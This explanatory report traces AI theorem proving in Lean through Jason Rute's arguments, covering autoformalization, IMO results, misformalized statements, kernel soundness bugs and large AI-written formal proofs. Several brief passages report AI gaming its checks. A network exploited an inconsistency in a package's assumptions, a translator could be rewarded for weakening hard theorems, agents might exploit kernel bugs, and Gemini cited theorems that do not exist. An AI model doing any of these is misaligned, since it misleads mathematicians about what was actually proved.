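Two weeks after the AlphaProof announcement, a newcomer to the forum asked whether anyone was building an open-source version. Rute asked whether the goal was a machine that takes three days and a lot of hardware to solve an olympiad problem, an attempt on open problems, research on easier benchmarks, or a practical tool for Lean users. He warned that AlphaProof might not lead to practical tools right away, and that most research systems, even the open-source ones, weren't polished enough for practical use.

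Albert Jiang agreed, but thought AI was already good enough to make ordinary Lean users more productive if somebody built the tools properly. Kim Morrison, a mathlib maintainer, said that nobody had done so because academics get little credit for the engineering, and guessed that the big companies were going straight for general programming models.

Rute made this gap the subject of his January 2025 talk, "The last mile". Lean accepts a file with a missing proof if the placeholder `sorry` stands in for it. One of Rute's ideas was to let users mark the missing proofs they wanted filled in, and have an AI work through them in the background. In the discussion of the talk, Tao called a server that did this the most promising approach in the near term. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician, asked how he could set one up for a project and was told there was no easy way yet. Morrison thought people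 wouldn't mark missing proofs until an AI tried to fill them in, but that the AI couldn't be trained until people had marked some. Lean already had a marker for wanted proofs, and people on the forum could find only about ten uses of it in mathlib.

By 2026 much of this existed. Best's *Aristotle, an AI theorem prover using Lean* (2026) showed Lean users how to get access to Harmonic's prover. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a combinatorics paper, describes extensive use of Aristotle to fill gaps in proofs and formalize informal arguments. This is close to what Rute had asked for, except that the users sent the gaps to the AI themselves. Leanstral 1.5 is free, and Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* gives instructions for running it inside a user's own Lean project, where it can work for hours on a single task. Users with suitable hardware can also download the model and run it themselves.

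The tools are still much better at contests than at everyday work. In July 2024, Rute urged mathlib's maintainers to write their own benchmarks, because researchers build whatever scores well on benchmarks. Mistral's test of real formalization work comes close to what he asked for, using changes that people submitted to Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Leanstral 1.5 scored 43.2 on it with eight attempts, about half of the 87% it scored on the Putnam problems.

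The software around a model also makes a large difference. *AIProver*, an outside system built on Leanstral 1.5, handles specialized Lean work for a general coding agent. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex on research-level formalization from 34.1% to 62.4%. Existing open models without Lean-specific software all stayed below 3.9%.

Upkeep is another problem. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) lists the first version as released on 16 March and retired on 30 June. Mistral AI then deprecated version 1.5 on 29 September, less than three months after announcing it. Anyone who downloaded the model can keep using it, but a mathematician who relied on Mistral's hosted service would have had to switch twice in a year.

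### The mathematician who kept quiet

Published work may also understate how useful AI already is. In January 2025, Rute wrote that a mathematician at a conference had told him about getting a major insight into a problem from ChatGPT. Rute found it sad that the man was reluctant to mention this in public, for instance in his paper, because it could make him look less bright.

This is one anecdote, and Rute couldn't remember which version of ChatGPT it involved. But if many mathematicians behave this way, outsiders will underestimate what AI contributes to research. There is also a bias in the other direction. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 olympiad problems, complained on the forum that AI researchers rarely publish their failures. In May 2025 Rute could point only to "examples (and rumors of examples)" of language models supplying ideas for research.

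Some mathematicians are now completely open about using AI. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) states that AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean version. The author chose the questions, selected among the results, edited the main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. A disclosure like this would have answered Rute's question about the man at the conference, but it can't show how many others still keep quiet.

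## Why he wants AI mathematics checked by machine

On 23 December 2024, three days after OpenAI announced o3, Rute argued on Bluesky that the most important thing AI still needed to solve open problems was autoformalization. He reasoned that AI models can already propose proofs of new results but are wrong too often to be trusted without checking, and that a proof assistant can determine whether a proof is correct "with absolute certainty". If all of this is true, AI still needs a program that translates a model's prose into Lean.

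He qualified this by saying that checking belongs inside the reasoning process as well as at its end, and that everyday formalization needs cheaper tools. A forum member called GasStationManager had made a similar point about the reasoning process two weeks earlier. At that time Rute (2024), in *is the AI for ITP community sleeping on o1?*, suggested letting OpenAI's o1 solve a problem in prose, after which "the rest would be auto-formalization". (ITP is interactive theorem proving, the use of proof assistants.) Rute had in mind a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, in which a model drafts an informal proof, a second step turns the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and an automatic prover fills the gaps.

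Leni Aniva, who had tried this with o1 in Lean, replied that it didn't work well. Rute wondered whether o1's informal proofs were worse or Lean was harder to translate into. He also noticed that Aniva's test allowed one attempt per problem, while the original method allowed 100, and that it used a weak program to fill the gaps. So his argument depended partly on other people fixing the translation step.

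### Szegedy's plan to learn both at once

Rute has been interested in autoformalization since at least June 2019, when he summarized an interview with Christian Szegedy for the Lean forum. Szegedy believed the only way to make AI mathematics tractable was to work on translating books and papers and on proving theorems at the same time, because each would strengthen the other.

Szegedy explained how in a manifesto that autumn. A neural network, the translator, would encode each theorem from images of mathematics papers as a long list of numbers. He preferred images to text because formulas and diagrams are so important in mathematics. A prover would use the numbers to guide its search for a formal theorem and proof. When a translation led to a new proof, the translator would get a reward and the prover would get another example to train on. A better prover could then confirm harder translations.

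Rute called the plan "incredibly ambitious" and suggested an easier start. The lab could train the network to translate between the libraries of different proof assistants, without telling it which symbols correspond, and leave ordinary prose until later. Szegedy answered that his lab had considered this but couldn't tell whether it would be a useful proof of concept or an unnecessary detour. Rute was still optimistic, because he thought even a halfway decent prover that could formalize some of the existing literature would have real value for mathematics and industry.

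At least as Rute summarized it, the reward is flawed because a translator can earn it by changing a hard theorem into an easy one. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. It matters less for practice problems, such as the million that AlphaProof trained on, because a system can still learn from a mistranslated problem.

### Gold medals in prose

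The IMO of July 2025 was evidence against the premise that models err too often to be believed. OpenAI announced on 19 July that a model had reached gold-medal level without using Lean, the internet or any other tool. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems, also writing its proofs in prose. Five perfect solutions earn 35 points, the gold threshold that year. OpenAI's result is less well supported, because Joseph Myers, who was at the contest, didn't think any of the official graders had marked its solutions.

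Rute responded on 20 July in the forum thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025). He said that a huge selling point of Lean the year before had been that it was the first, and at the time the only, way to do well at the IMO, but that this was starting to change. He also thought the result could help people who work on Lean, because OpenAI's method apparently worked on tasks whose output a computer can't easily check. He listed autoformalization, correcting formalization mistakes and splitting proofs into lemmas as such tasks. If he was right, progress on proofs written in prose could also make AI better at translating prose into Lean.

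The day before, in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), Chris Birkbeck had said he'd like to see companies spend that much computing on a public collection of open conjectures stated in Lean. Rute asked him, if the AI returned a solution in English, "Would you read it?" Rute called this the next test for AI that works in prose. He said it had to either be right so often that its proofs were worth reading or filter out its own wrong answers.

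Birkbeck wanted Lean, and said he wouldn't spend more than about ten minutes on an AI's prose proof. Martin Dvořák just said "No." Kelly Davis wanted both versions, with Lean as the authoritative one. Andy Jiang would read the first proof a system submitted, but wasn't sure he would read a second if the first was wrong. Shreyas Srinivas objected on principle, saying that tools should produce output that can be verified and shouldn't make humans do their work for them.

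Unlike the others, Junyan Xu generally trusted proofs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and thought its mistakes were probably honest ones that could be corrected. Birkbeck replied that he trusted Gemini too, but not at research level, where it had made up plausible-sounding theorems to cite.

These were a handful of people on a forum for Lean users, so it's unsurprising that most preferred Lean. Their reluctance to check AI proofs by hand still makes sense. If checking a proof takes a day and one in ten is right, a mathematician reads for ten days, on average, to get one correct result. Contest graders have much less to read and already know a solution. The gold medals therefore weakened Rute's premise much more for olympiad problems than for research.

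### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement anyone cares about. Take "if a − b = 0, then a = b". This is true for integers. On Lean's natural numbers 1 − 2 = 0, so a = 1 and b = 2 is a counterexample. The two versions differ by one word in Lean (`omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic):

```lean
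theorem for_integers (a b : Int) (h : a - b = 0) : a = b := by omega
theorem for_naturals (a b : Nat) (h : a - b = 0) : a = b := by omega
```

Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second. This is the harmless kind of misformalization, since the statement became false and nobody can prove it. The dangerous kind makes the statement easier:

```lean
theorem anything (a b : Nat) (h : a - b < 0) : a = b + 100 := by omega
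```

This is nonsense for integers, but Lean accepts it for natural numbers. No natural number is less than 0, so the assumption is never true, and anything follows from it. The proof is valid but establishes nothing about a and b.

During the 2025 IMO, Rute asked the teams running Lean-based systems whether they'd use formal versions of the problems translated by AI, versions translated by people, or the ones Myers was publishing with suggested conventions. He didn't say which he preferred. Kevin Buzzard had already complained in Jiang's thread that teams could choose their own translation, and might privately try several until they found one on which their system made progress. Buzzard had suggested an official Lean version to the organizers and got no reply.

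Translation problems also turn up in research. In November 2026 Buzzard published a guide to AI-generated Lean, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, on his blog, Xena. He looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code the month before. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the headline result.

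### Trusting the checker

Rute's "absolute certainty" also depends on Lean itself being sound, which Thomas Hales addressed in October 2026. Lean uses type theory, which avoids the paradoxes of early set theory by treating the troublesome expressions as syntax errors. For mathematicians more used to sets, Hales points to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, which would be a much bigger problem than a flaw in Lean.

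That argument is about the logic, but the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about repeating a simple rule on whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel, from which it had been copied, and the project to prove lean4lean correct hadn't yet reached that part. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

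The developers' main answer was to prove a checker correct. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and relying on it is slightly circular because the official kernel checked it. A compiler bug could still cause trouble, so there is a second version in another programming language.

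It isn't clear how much of a threat AI is here. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports that Breitner, who supervised the work, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The network Rute helped to build in 2024 did exploit an inconsistency, but it was in a package's assumptions, not in the checker. "Absolute certainty" was too strong a claim, but a proof that several independent checkers accept is still far safer than one that a couple of referees have read.

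### The definitions that mathlib lacks

In Nguyễn's thread of May 2025, Buzzard objected to relying on formal systems because mathlib didn't cover most of the definitions in modern research. A model that worked in prose could answer questions that nobody could state in Lean. The library was growing, but so was the backlog of contributions waiting for review, and faster than linearly. He added that humans had claimed all the tasks in his own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody had tried to use AI on them.

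This is a serious problem for Rute's conclusion, because AI can't do much to translate mathematics into a formal language that lacks definitions for the subject. Six months earlier, in Eric's thread, Rute had suggested "AI for building Mathlib" as an "easy solution" after Myers remarked that AI for olympiad problems was developing faster than mathlib's coverage of them. Rute said he was joking a bit but also somewhat serious, and that he didn't know exactly what was holding back large-scale autoformalization.

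Siddhartha Gadgil, who was working on it, named three things, which were automation for the obvious steps that human proofs leave out, search to find the right theorem in mathlib, and tools that disprove bad translations. He thought these tools were the weakest of the three. Rute replied that all three were much stronger in research papers than in the tools people had, and that it was time to build practical versions.

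By October 2026 AI had written a library called Tau Ceti with more than 3 million lines, compared with mathlib's 2.5 million, but a larger library isn't necessarily better. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Buzzard's objection also still applies in places. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib before anyone can start on a proof.

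### Fermat and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and relied on much earlier work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced that Claude had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Hales's team had needed about 20 work-years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Two months after Anthropic's announcement, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that a team of 1,000 agents had repeated the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

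Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof of the same theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it checks out. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he says that we learn essentially nothing mathematically from it, since he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and the code faithfully follows the early literature. He was impressed by the translation of that literature into code, and he expects machines to start formalizing new research as it appears and to flag incomplete arguments in his field. But his own project was also meant to add to mathlib and produce a document that helps people explore the modern proof, and he doubted that Anthropic would supply the document.

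The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof is many thousands of pages long. According to Xena, the company Axiom had announced by November 2026 that its AI system had proved the theorem in Lean. The file that states the theorem relies on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti.

The statement of the theorem is the weak point. A person can check a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but the statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would usually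 be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof wouldn't reveal a definition that was too broad, though, so somebody should still read the definitions.

### A proof with no paper

Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note, and the proof itself was in almost the form that Rute's argument calls for. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean source code. According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to read one.

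The checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions from Buzzard's guide: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

The statement was easy to check this time. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published it more than a year earlier as part of mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statement is that wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. It also excludes the input 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

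Sutherland (2026) logged the other checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Five files hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't handle one construction in the proof and gave no verdict, so he used a newer one. A suspicious reader might worry that Anthropic's model wrote both the proof and con-leche, and that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, but Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently, and Lean's official kernel accepted the proof too.

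None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Rute wanted machine checking as a way to know that a result is correct, and Lean served that purpose here. According to Torres, on the day the proof came out, the mathematician Ravi Vakil also shared Alessandro Masullo's attempt at the hypothesis, a 940-page human-written draft. Readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.
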